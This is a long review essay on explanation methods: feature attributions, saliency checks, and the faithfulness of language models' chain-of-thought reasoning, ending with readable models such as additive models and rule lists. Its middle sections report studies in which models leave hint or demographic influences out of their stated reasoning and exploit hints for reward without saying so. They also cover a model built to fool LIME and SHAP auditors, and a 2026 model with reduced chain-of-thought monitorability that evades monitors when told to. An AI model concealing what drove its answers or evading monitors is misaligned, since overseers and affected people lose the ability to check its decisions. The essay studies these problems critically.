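Some of the trouble is mathematical and would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its reference output, and the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The researchers proved that for a sufficiently flexible class of models, someone who uses such attributions to infer how the model responds to a small change in a feature may do no better than random guessing.

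Two lenders' models that score borrowers only on debt show why. The first gives a score of 55 at a debt of 5,000 and falls steadily to 40 at 15,000. The second also gives 55 at 5,000, but drops to 35 at 12,000 and rises to 40 at 15,000. With a debt of 5,000 as the reference, the attribution to debt for a borrower who owes 15,000 must be −15 in both models, because no other feature contributes to the difference. Yet paying off 1,000 would raise that borrower's score with the first lender and lower it with the second.

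The result applies to flexible models, such as neural networks, and to questions about what happens near the actual case. Attributions can still help a reader who wants to know how the applicant differs from the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a precisely stated question, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. For the borrower, that means submitting the application again with a debt of 14.

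### Heat maps and scrambled networks

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys the learning. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, progressively through the layers or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They compared the maps by eye and with three numerical measures of similarity.

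*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the maps produced by guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM turned out to be insensitive to the model's weights and training data. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, produces sharp pictures that often show the object's outline clearly. A doctor could find such a picture convincing even though an untrained network could produce an almost identical one.

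*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. In a photograph with one prominent object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because nothing else is there. For a fairer test, the paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

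This reply weakens the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. But someone with an ordinary photograph of one object still can't tell whether the map reflects the network or just the picture. The weight test also can't show that a map is right, since a map could change a lot when the weights change and be wrong both times.

A map can also be accurate and explain very little. Afroogh and colleagues describe an example from Cynthia Rudin in which a photograph of a dog produced almost the same map for the label "husky" as for "flute". Rudin argues for using readable models instead.

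### Models and lenders that mislead on purpose

The errors described so far are accidental, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can also build a model to deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on artificial cases, many of which look unlike real data. According to Hinns and colleagues, a model can therefore be biased on real data while its explanations appear unbiased.

The lender could do it by adding a component that recognises artificial applications, such as those whose phone prefix contradicts the postcode. The system would apply the postcode penalty to real applicants, but use only income and debt to score artificial ones. Most of the scores that LIME and SHAP collected would then come from the rule without the penalty, so their explanations would describe that rule.

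An honest lender has no reason to build such a thing, and more realistic samples would make it harder to hide. An auditor could also look for pairs of real applicants who are nearly identical except for the flag. Hinns and colleagues report that there are several ways to detect this kind of manipulation, but that in general they can't eliminate it.

A provider can choose among true explanations without tampering with the model. The lender's three counterfactuals each change one feature, so they tie under a rule that prefers the fewest changes. The lender can therefore always tell applicants to reduce their debt and never mention the postcode. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's stated criterion, including its rule for breaking ties. They tested how easily an auditor could detect cherry-picking, using census records and a model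 that classifies people by income. The provider in the test, Bob, ran DiCE ten times for each person and avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor who repeated the procedure could tell that Bob hadn't picked the nearest counterfactual when he claimed he had. When he claimed to pick the one with the fewest changes, the auditor could not tell from the first ten cases that this was false, but could tell from 8 of the first 100.

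The auditor in that test had the code, the model and the random seeds. In a further experiment, Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs, one with the restriction on sensitive features and one without. In 25 pairs, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average than the unrestricted one, so the random variation was large enough to hide the selection. A provider can also look at the available explanations first and then announce whichever respectable criterion ranks its preferred one first.

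Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect selective explanations afterwards. That seems right for the lender, because a regulator could require it to list every change to a single feature that would have led to approval. For a model with several hundred features, someone would again have to decide what to leave off the list.

### Scores against known answers

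Nobody knows the correct attributions for real data, so researchers also test explainers on artificial tasks where they can calculate the correct attributions. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used three such tasks, each with 20 features, only 5 or 6 of which affected the correct answer. He trained a neural network on each task and compared five explanation methods, including his own.

The table shows how closely each method's ranking of features matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The percentages in brackets are the share of attribution that went to irrelevant features. Spreading attribution evenly over all features would have put 70% to 75% of it on irrelevant ones.

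| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| Input × gradient | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |

LIME did well when the task was a weighted sum and badly otherwise, as the loan example suggested it would. On the task with interactions, it was only slightly better than spreading attribution evenly across the features. SHAP did better, but it still gave half of its attribution to features that had nothing to do with the answer.

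These scores probably overstate how unfaithful the methods are, because Katakam derived the correct attributions from the rule that generated the data, and the network may have learned something else. On the two harder tasks, the network got every training case right, including those with deliberately noisy labels, but only about 85% of new ones. It may well have used irrelevant features to memorise some cases, and a faithful explanation would then have to include those features.

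The benchmark also discards the signs, so an explanation that wrongly counted a higher income against the applicant would not lose any points. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, designed both the winning method and the tasks, so someone else needs to confirm his ranking.

He also compared the methods on two real datasets, one covering 30,000 credit card customers. For each method, he replaced the highest-ranked features with their average values, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. The five methods scored almost the same, between 0.374 and 0.383 on the credit card data. This suggests any of them can identify roughly which features matter across a population. The test doesn't measure whether any of them gives a particular customer the right reasons, because it averages over all customers before removing any features.

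### Verification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to verify an opaque model's outputs, in place of post-hoc explanations for the people who rely on it. The experts would test the model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify it for particular uses and keep records that others could audit. Everyone else would rely on the experts' judgement, much as patients take acetaminophen because clinical trials have shown that it works, although its mechanism is still not fully understood.

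Part of their case rests on the point that a complete explanation would simply be the model again. A post-hoc method therefore has to describe the model with a second model that doesn't fully match it. They argue that someone then needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end. This isn't convincing, because measuring an approximation's error doesn't require another explanation. For example, LIME's narrow fit predicts a score of 35 for a debt of 10, the model gives 45, and the consultant can report the difference. The failed tests are much better evidence for their position, although the replies to some of those tests deserve more weight than the paper gives them.

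Verification would work better for some recommendations than for others. A biopsy can show whether a system was right about a scan. A lender's experts could check the approvals, but they would mostly have to guess about the refusals, for which no repayment records exist. A certificate for the whole system can't show an applicant that the system got their case wrong, and it wouldn't satisfy the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that experts may share the biases of their discipline, that reviews may cause delays, and that powerful interests may capture the panels.

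They concede that LIME, SHAP and gradient methods help developers find faults and improve models, and they want to keep these methods for that purpose under another name, "model-centered interpretability". Ribeiro and colleagues had already used LIME this way to find that a text classifier relied on words from message headers.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, since an unfaithful explanation should mislead a developer as easily as anyone else. Afroogh and colleagues describe a case in which this nearly happened. A language model chose protocols for brain scans, and integrated gradients highlighted words as the basis for its choices. Removing those words made the model much less accurate, so they did seem to affect its choices. Yet experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms. It was impossible to tell from the highlights alone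 whether the model was relying on the wrong words or the highlights were incomplete.

The ability to follow up on an explanation protects a developer. At the lender, a developer who sees −20 next to the postcode can treat it as a hypothesis, remove the flag, rerun the refused applications and count how many pass. An applicant who receives the same number in a letter can't do this because they lack access to the model. A regulator or consultant who could submit test applications would be in nearly the same position as the developer.

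## The reasons a language model gives for its own answer

The consultant in the loan example had to infer reasons from test applications because the lender's model produced only a score. A language model can also write out reasons. An employer who uses one to screen job applicants gets a paragraph of justification with each recommendation and can ask for more detail. The text is usually clear and sensible, which makes it plausible but doesn't make it faithful to how the model reached its recommendation.

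### Before the answer and after it

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it. Many current models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes its answer partly from these steps, so they can influence it. A justification that someone requests afterwards can't have influenced the answer, because the model writes it to go with an answer that is already part of the input.

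Neither kind of text is automatically a record of the computation. To produce each piece of text, the network does a long series of calculations and outputs only the result. No component translates those calculations into words. Developers train models to write text that resembles good reasoning or leads to correct answers, and a chain of thought can do both while leaving out something that affected the answer.

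A chain of thought (CoT) is more informative when the task is too hard to do without one. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before it outputs the next piece of text. In a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as people do with long division. If a model fails without the written steps and succeeds with them, some of the calculation must have gone through the text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) cite a distinction by Emmons and colleagues between "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalization". They add that even a chain the model needs may not contain everything it used.

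A capable model can make many recommendations about people without writing out steps. It can answer yes or no to a CV or a loan application immediately, so the text it writes need not include the real basis of its choice.

### Two CVs that differ in one name

Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview applicants for a software job. Neil Carter's CV lists six years of experience. The model recommends rejecting him and gives as its reason that six years "falls short of the depth this role needs". Someone changes only the first name, to Neila, and resubmits the CV. The model now recommends an interview, citing "six years of solid, relevant experience", and neither explanation mentions the name.

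Experience can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both CVs. But the model may give different answers to the same input, so one pair could differ by chance. The employer tests 1,000 CVs in both versions. In 55 pairs only the female version gets an interview, and in 25 only the male version does. If the name made no difference, those 80 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would happen only about once in a thousand tests. The employer can conclude that a female name raises the interview rate by 3 percentage points, but can't tell which of the 55 recommendations depended on the name.

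The reason Neil received may also be partly true. With ten years of experience, he might have got the interview under either name. But his experience doesn't explain why the model rejected him and not Neila.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran tests like this on seven language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model proposed attributes that might matter, and others wrote versions of each application with and without them. The researchers looked for attributes that significantly shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates in this way and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points.

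In one of their loan cases, which closely resembles the invented example, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

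An edit meant to change one attribute can also change others. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed attributes after a quality check. The model that judged whether a text cited an attribute agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. The method still caught 85% of the biases that the researchers had planted in a model while instructing it to keep them out of its reasoning.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

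The effect of a name is small, so detecting it takes many cases. Researchers can learn more from each case by planting a stronger cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding cues to reasoning problems, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in the chains of thought.

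In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed chain was not necessarily faithful.

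Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that added text to the question switched the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought presented the hint as something the answer depended on. Overall, 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more likely to do this.

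Young scored the same cases with a second method, which searched each chain of thought for telltale phrases and sent it to a panel of three other models only if there were none. The two methods often disagreed.

| Hint in the prompt | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
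| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A chain of thought passed the phrase test if it mentioned what the professor believed, even if it argued for the answer on other grounds. Most of the chains seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer. A reader who wants to know why the model chose that answer needs the chain to give the opinion as a basis, not just mention it.

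DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his judge applied a broader standard. Such a score therefore applies only to a model tested with particular hints and a particular judge, not to the same model screening CVs.

If a hint changes a model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the chain has omitted a cause of the answer. This doesn't show that the omission was deliberate or that the steps in the chain had no effect. A few of the answers might have changed without the hint, especially where the model was close to guessing. Passing this test by mentioning the hint is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that mentions a hint attributed to a professor may still leave out the influence of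 a job candidate's name. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Users may also see less than researchers do. Many systems keep the chain of thought separate from the final answer, and even outside evaluators don't always get access to it. Young searched both parts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that a chain of thought often repeats the question, while a final answer is short. Either way, someone in Neil's position would probably read only the final answer.

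### Editing the reasoning

Another test changes the chain of thought but not the question. Young recounts that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. They cut chains off early, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the steps, then checked whether the answer changed. Answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

If the answer stays the same after someone deletes the second half of a chain of reasoning, the model didn't need that half. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work that probed models' internal activity and found that some had fixed their answer early but kept writing reasoning. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the whole chain had no effect, because the first half may have contained all the necessary steps. When someone inserts a mistake instead, the answer may stay the same because the model corrected the mistake.

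The model's chain of thought about Neil could pass this test. If the employer changed "falls short of" to "exceeds", the model might well recommend an interview, which would show that the sentence about experience influenced the result. But the test would not reveal that Neil's name had influenced that sentence. The hint test is better at finding such omissions because it changes the input and checks whether the text mentions the change.

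### Comparing the reasons with the network's activity

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, tested explanations requested after the answer by comparing them with the network's internal activity while it answered. One of their tasks used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first work out that the director was Ingmar Bergman and then that he was Swedish. The researchers asked the model to explain its answer, and a second model picked out the director named in the explanation. They then used a decoding method to translate the network's activity into words, and counted the explanation as faithful if the same director appeared in those words.

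In Gemma-2 27B, the largest model tested, 68.8% of the explanations for correct answers passed, compared with 48.4% in the smallest. Even the largest model answered only 22.3% of the questions correctly. Across all the models, the decoder found the correct middle step in the network's activity for only 48% to 65% of the correct answers. The models may often have used a direct association between the film and the country, then supplied the director when asked to explain. But the decoder may also have missed the director in some cases, and finding him wouldn't prove that the model used that step to reach its answer.

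The second task, sorting news articles and legal texts into categories, provides stronger evidence. The researchers reduced a concept's presence in the network's activity and measured whether the probability of the model's answer changed. They scored each explanation as follows:

faithfulness = concepts mentioned that affected the answer / all concepts mentioned

Average scores for correct answers ranged from 54.6% to 96.0% on news and from 53.0% to 94.8% on legal texts. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. Gemma-2 9B scored 96.0% on news, while the 27B version scored 74.0%.

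The formula counts only the reasons that the explanation mentions, so it can detect a reason the model made up but not one it left out. If the model justified Neil's rejection by his experience alone, and experience had any effect, the explanation would score 100% no matter how much the name also affected the decision.

### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

Developers use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. A chain is useful for this if it contains enough for a reader to work out what the model did, even if it isn't completely faithful. This property is called monitorability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

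OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and a second model reads its chain of thought, then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. OpenAI compares the second model's reply with the known truth, and the score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed at longer lengths.

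In two of the test settings it didn't. In one of them, a set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. This is the same pattern as in Neil's case. However, Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the text a user would read had become more faithful even though the chain of thought had not.

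OpenAI also cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought (written reasoning) may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that a model must write out its reasoning on hard tasks, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it. In one test, a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it answered correctly after a chain of thought about sunlight crossing a wooden desk. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models write), Astra followed instructions about what to write 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

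OpenAI stresses that the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. These points fairly qualify the evidence about evasion, but they don't explain the lower scores on the health questions and similar tests, where nobody told the model to hide anything. OpenAI also writes that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

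### Why stated reasons are still worth reading

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has also said that reading chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. The same article mentions a 2025 paper by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others that called this form of oversight valuable but "fragile", and Astra's results support both descriptions.

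When a model explains a single recommendation, a bad reason in the text is much stronger evidence of a problem than the absence of one is evidence that there is no problem. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more openly than the other models did. In university admissions, it sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour because the person "adds diversity value". An admissions officer who read that would know what to investigate, but one who found only grades in another model's chain of thought could not conclude that demographics had played no part.

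Stated reasons also contain claims that people can check. If Neil's CV actually lists nine years of experience, the model's explanation contains an error, whether or not it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, and the employer can correct the figure and run the model again. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that users must be able to challenge a premise and see how the challenge changes the conclusion. Neil's employer is safer treating the sentence about experience as a claim to test than as the reason for the result.

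### Attempts to make the reasons more accurate

Training a model to reason at length doesn't appear to be enough to make its stated reasoning faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without this training, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both on loan applications. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding Claude for correct answers made its chains of thought only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought included this less than 2% of the time.

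Bhan and colleagues found a direction in a language model's internal activity that separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. When they pushed the activity along that direction as the model wrote an explanation, between 8% and 11% of the unfaithful explanations became faithful. They used their own measure both to find the direction and to judge the result, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed with a different test.

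A model rewarded directly for reasoning that looks honest could learn to make its reasoning look honest while leaving out whatever would be penalised. OpenAI is looking for training methods that make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without giving the model an incentive to conceal things. It is also investigating ways to monitor the network's internal activity instead of its text, and says it is uncertain whether any of this will work.

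Young describes a system by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into a program, such as a few lines of Python, and then runs the program to get the answer. The written steps therefore produce the answer, and a person can check each one. This suits arithmetic and formal logic better than open-ended judgements. An employer could have a model write a program that scores CVs by years of experience, and Neil could verify his score. But if the model wrote a new program for each applicant, the applicant's name could still affect how many years the program required.

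## Models whose calculation can be read directly

A readable model is one simple or structured enough that a person can follow its calculation directly. If a program scores CVs by years of experience, for example, Neil can check his score by reading the steps that produced it. The same calculation produces the recommendation and its explanation, so the explanation can't misstate how the recommendation was made, the way the lender's letter about debt did. The explanation can still be too long to follow, and the rule can still be a bad one.

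### Reading the loan rule

The lender's rule is a readable model that the lender keeps secret. Anyone who had it could write the refusal as a sum, with money in thousands:

40 + 30 for income − 15 for debt − 15 for the flag − 10 for the flag with debt above 10 = 30

LIME, the Shapley values and the counterfactuals all failed to show that the last deduction applies only when an applicant has both a flagged postcode and a debt above 10,000. The rule itself states this condition next to the deduction. The applicant can see that paying off 4,000 would gain 4 points, that paying off 5,000 would gain 15, and that each further thousand would gain only 1. They can also see that the deduction would not apply to someone with the same debt in an unflagged postcode. A developer reading the same line would want to know why the deduction starts just above 10,000 and whether the records of defaults support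 it.

### Points, rule lists and trees

The simplest readable models look as if a person drew them up on paper. A points-based score, for example, adds up a few whole-number points for facts about a case. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that the RiskSLIM learning algorithm built to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Among its five items, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a predicted risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9% and 1 means 50%. Of two people with no prior arrests, the one released at 45 therefore has a predicted risk of 11.9% and the one released at 22 a risk of 50%. Anyone who reads the score can see that age alone makes this difference and can debate whether age should count this much.

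Choosing the points is a hard search problem. RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error + λ × number of items that carry points

where λ sets how much extra error the developer will accept in order to drop an item. Algorithms for rule lists and decision trees can minimise a similar sum, with the share of misclassified training cases as the error and the number of rules or end points as the size. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

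A rule list checks its conditions in order and stops at the first that applies. One of Rudin's examples, which an algorithm called CORELS produced, has only three conditions. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree could easily represent the lender's joint penalty, with a question about the flag followed by one about the debt. It would do badly with the rest of the rule, where 2,000 of income offsets 1,000 of debt at every level, because it would need many questions to approximate that steady trade-off. Trees also grow quickly, and one with six levels of questions can have 64 end points. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa,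 Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable models and limited trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Older algorithms pick the questions one by one, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where 5 would do. Newer ones search for the best small tree, but Billa and colleagues found that methods of this kind take much longer to train.

### One curve per feature

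Additive models allow more flexibility. Each feature gets its own curve, which can bend, jump or stay flat as the data require, and the model adds up the heights of the curves at a person's values. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, noted that people could interpret such models, but that they were significantly less accurate than models that let features interact. They proposed adding a small number of terms that each depend on two features:

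g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features, which software can draw as a heat map. E[y] is the expected outcome, and g converts it to a scale on which the terms add up. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the total is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, −2.2 means about 10%, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

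The lender's joint penalty is a pair term. If the four combinations of flag or no flag and debt above or below 10,000 were equally common and otherwise alike, the best model with only single-feature curves would score every applicant 2.5 points too high or too low, an error that a pair term removes. The refused applicant, for example, would get 32.5 instead of 30.

However, it may not make the penalty easy to spot. The usual training procedure fits the single curves first and uses pairs only to reduce the remaining errors. On the same assumptions, the finished model would reproduce the lender's scores exactly, but its postcode graph would show a gap of 20 points, its debt graph an extra drop of 5 points just above 10,000, and its heat map corrections of 2.5 points up or down. A reader would have to combine all three to discover that the 10-point penalty applies only when an applicant has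 both a flag and a high debt.

### Predicting concepts before deciding

A photograph or the text of a CV has no ready-made features for a points score to use. A concept bottleneck model supplies them. A neural network h reads the raw input and estimates a short list of concepts that people have named, and a simpler model g then makes the recommendation from those estimates alone:

concepts = h(input)
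recommendation = g(concepts)

Developers need training examples in which people have marked the concepts as well as the final answer.

Suppose Neil's prospective employer uses a model that estimates two concepts from each CV, relevant experience and leadership, on a scale from 0 to 1. It recommends an interview if 3 × experience + 2 × leadership is at least 3. The model estimates Neil's experience at 0.70 and his leadership at 0.40, which gives a total of 2.9, so it rejects him. Neil can see how much each concept counted. A recruiter who knows that he has led a team can replace the 0.40 and recalculate the total.

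But only the second step is readable. Nobody can follow how the network turned the CV into 0.70, and that number may reflect more than experience. If the same CV under the name Neila gets 0.74 for experience and the same 0.40 for leadership, the total is 3.02 and she gets the interview, so the "experience" number also depends on the name. Training can encourage this. If developers train both steps together to match past hiring decisions that favoured women, raising the experience estimate for women by a few hundredths reduces the loss.

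Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the second step leaves less room for leaks. Neil and Neila would both get 1 for experience and 0 for leadership, and both would get an interview. But rounding also discards real differences in experience, and a name could still push a borderline estimate from 0.49 to 0.51. The employer is more likely to catch the leak by swapping the names on many CVs and comparing the unrounded concept estimates, since these can change even when the recommendation doesn't.

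### The asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models began in the mid-1990s with a project on pneumonia. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

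The project was also testing a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account for the scientific society AAAS, describes how the team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in a later talk that patients with asthma also tend to seek treatment sooner.

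The rule accurately described the records, but it was dangerous for deciding whom to admit. A hospital that followed it could have sent asthmatic patients home because earlier ones had survived in intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. Nobody looked inside them to check, but the assumption was reasonable because more accurate models are unlikely to miss a pattern that simple rules can find. The team could have tried to repair the networks, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that the rule learner had missed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone noticing. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but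 as a negative weight that a person could see and change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on records of 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. The model has 46 features, each with its own graph, and 10 pair terms chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. It learned the asthma pattern again, and its graph for asthma shows the risk going down. An expert can delete the graph, which sets its contribution to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The researchers centre each graph's contribution to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions as a whole. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before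 editing either graph.

Changing the asthma term is easy, but it is hard to know what the new value should be. Setting it to zero assumes that asthma adds no risk, which the doctors would dispute. Any positive value would be an expert's estimate, because learning it from data would require records of asthmatic patients who did not get the usual care, and Caruana notes that collecting these would be unethical. Part of the error could also remain in the model's other graphs. For example, if many of the wheezing patients had asthma, the graph for wheezing may still understate their risk.

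### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin thinks that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The main step in the argument, which Afroogh and colleagues also rely on, is that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader cannot tell whether their own case is one of the wrong ones.

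A short statement about a single case can still be exact, like the lender's sentence about the score without the flag. The applicant has no way to verify it, but could if the model were readable and published.

Rudin also gives practical reasons for using readable models. COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. If staff make a mistake in 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. The tool also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, a judge could see what was missing and allow for it. Rudin reports that the short CORELS rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also observes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would itself be a readable model if its owner published it.

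The owner of an opaque model has a reason not to build a readable one, because it is hard to charge for a rule that fits on a card. Rudin therefore suggests a law that would prohibit opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This is easier to enforce, but a company selling an opaque model would have little reason to build a strong competitor to it. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to keep companies careful. A regulator could get better evidence by having someone else build the readable model.

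Both proposals depend on how often readable models are as accurate as opaque ones. If they usually are, an organisation has little excuse for relying on approximate explanations. But choosing a readable model that misses more tumours than an opaque one would harm patients.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA's 2016 announcement of its Explainable AI programme included a chart that showed more accurate kinds of model as harder to explain. Rudin objects that the chart's axes had no units and that it was not based on data. Caruana and colleagues found no such pattern in hospital data. The table gives the AUC of five methods on the pneumonia records and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

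| Method | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

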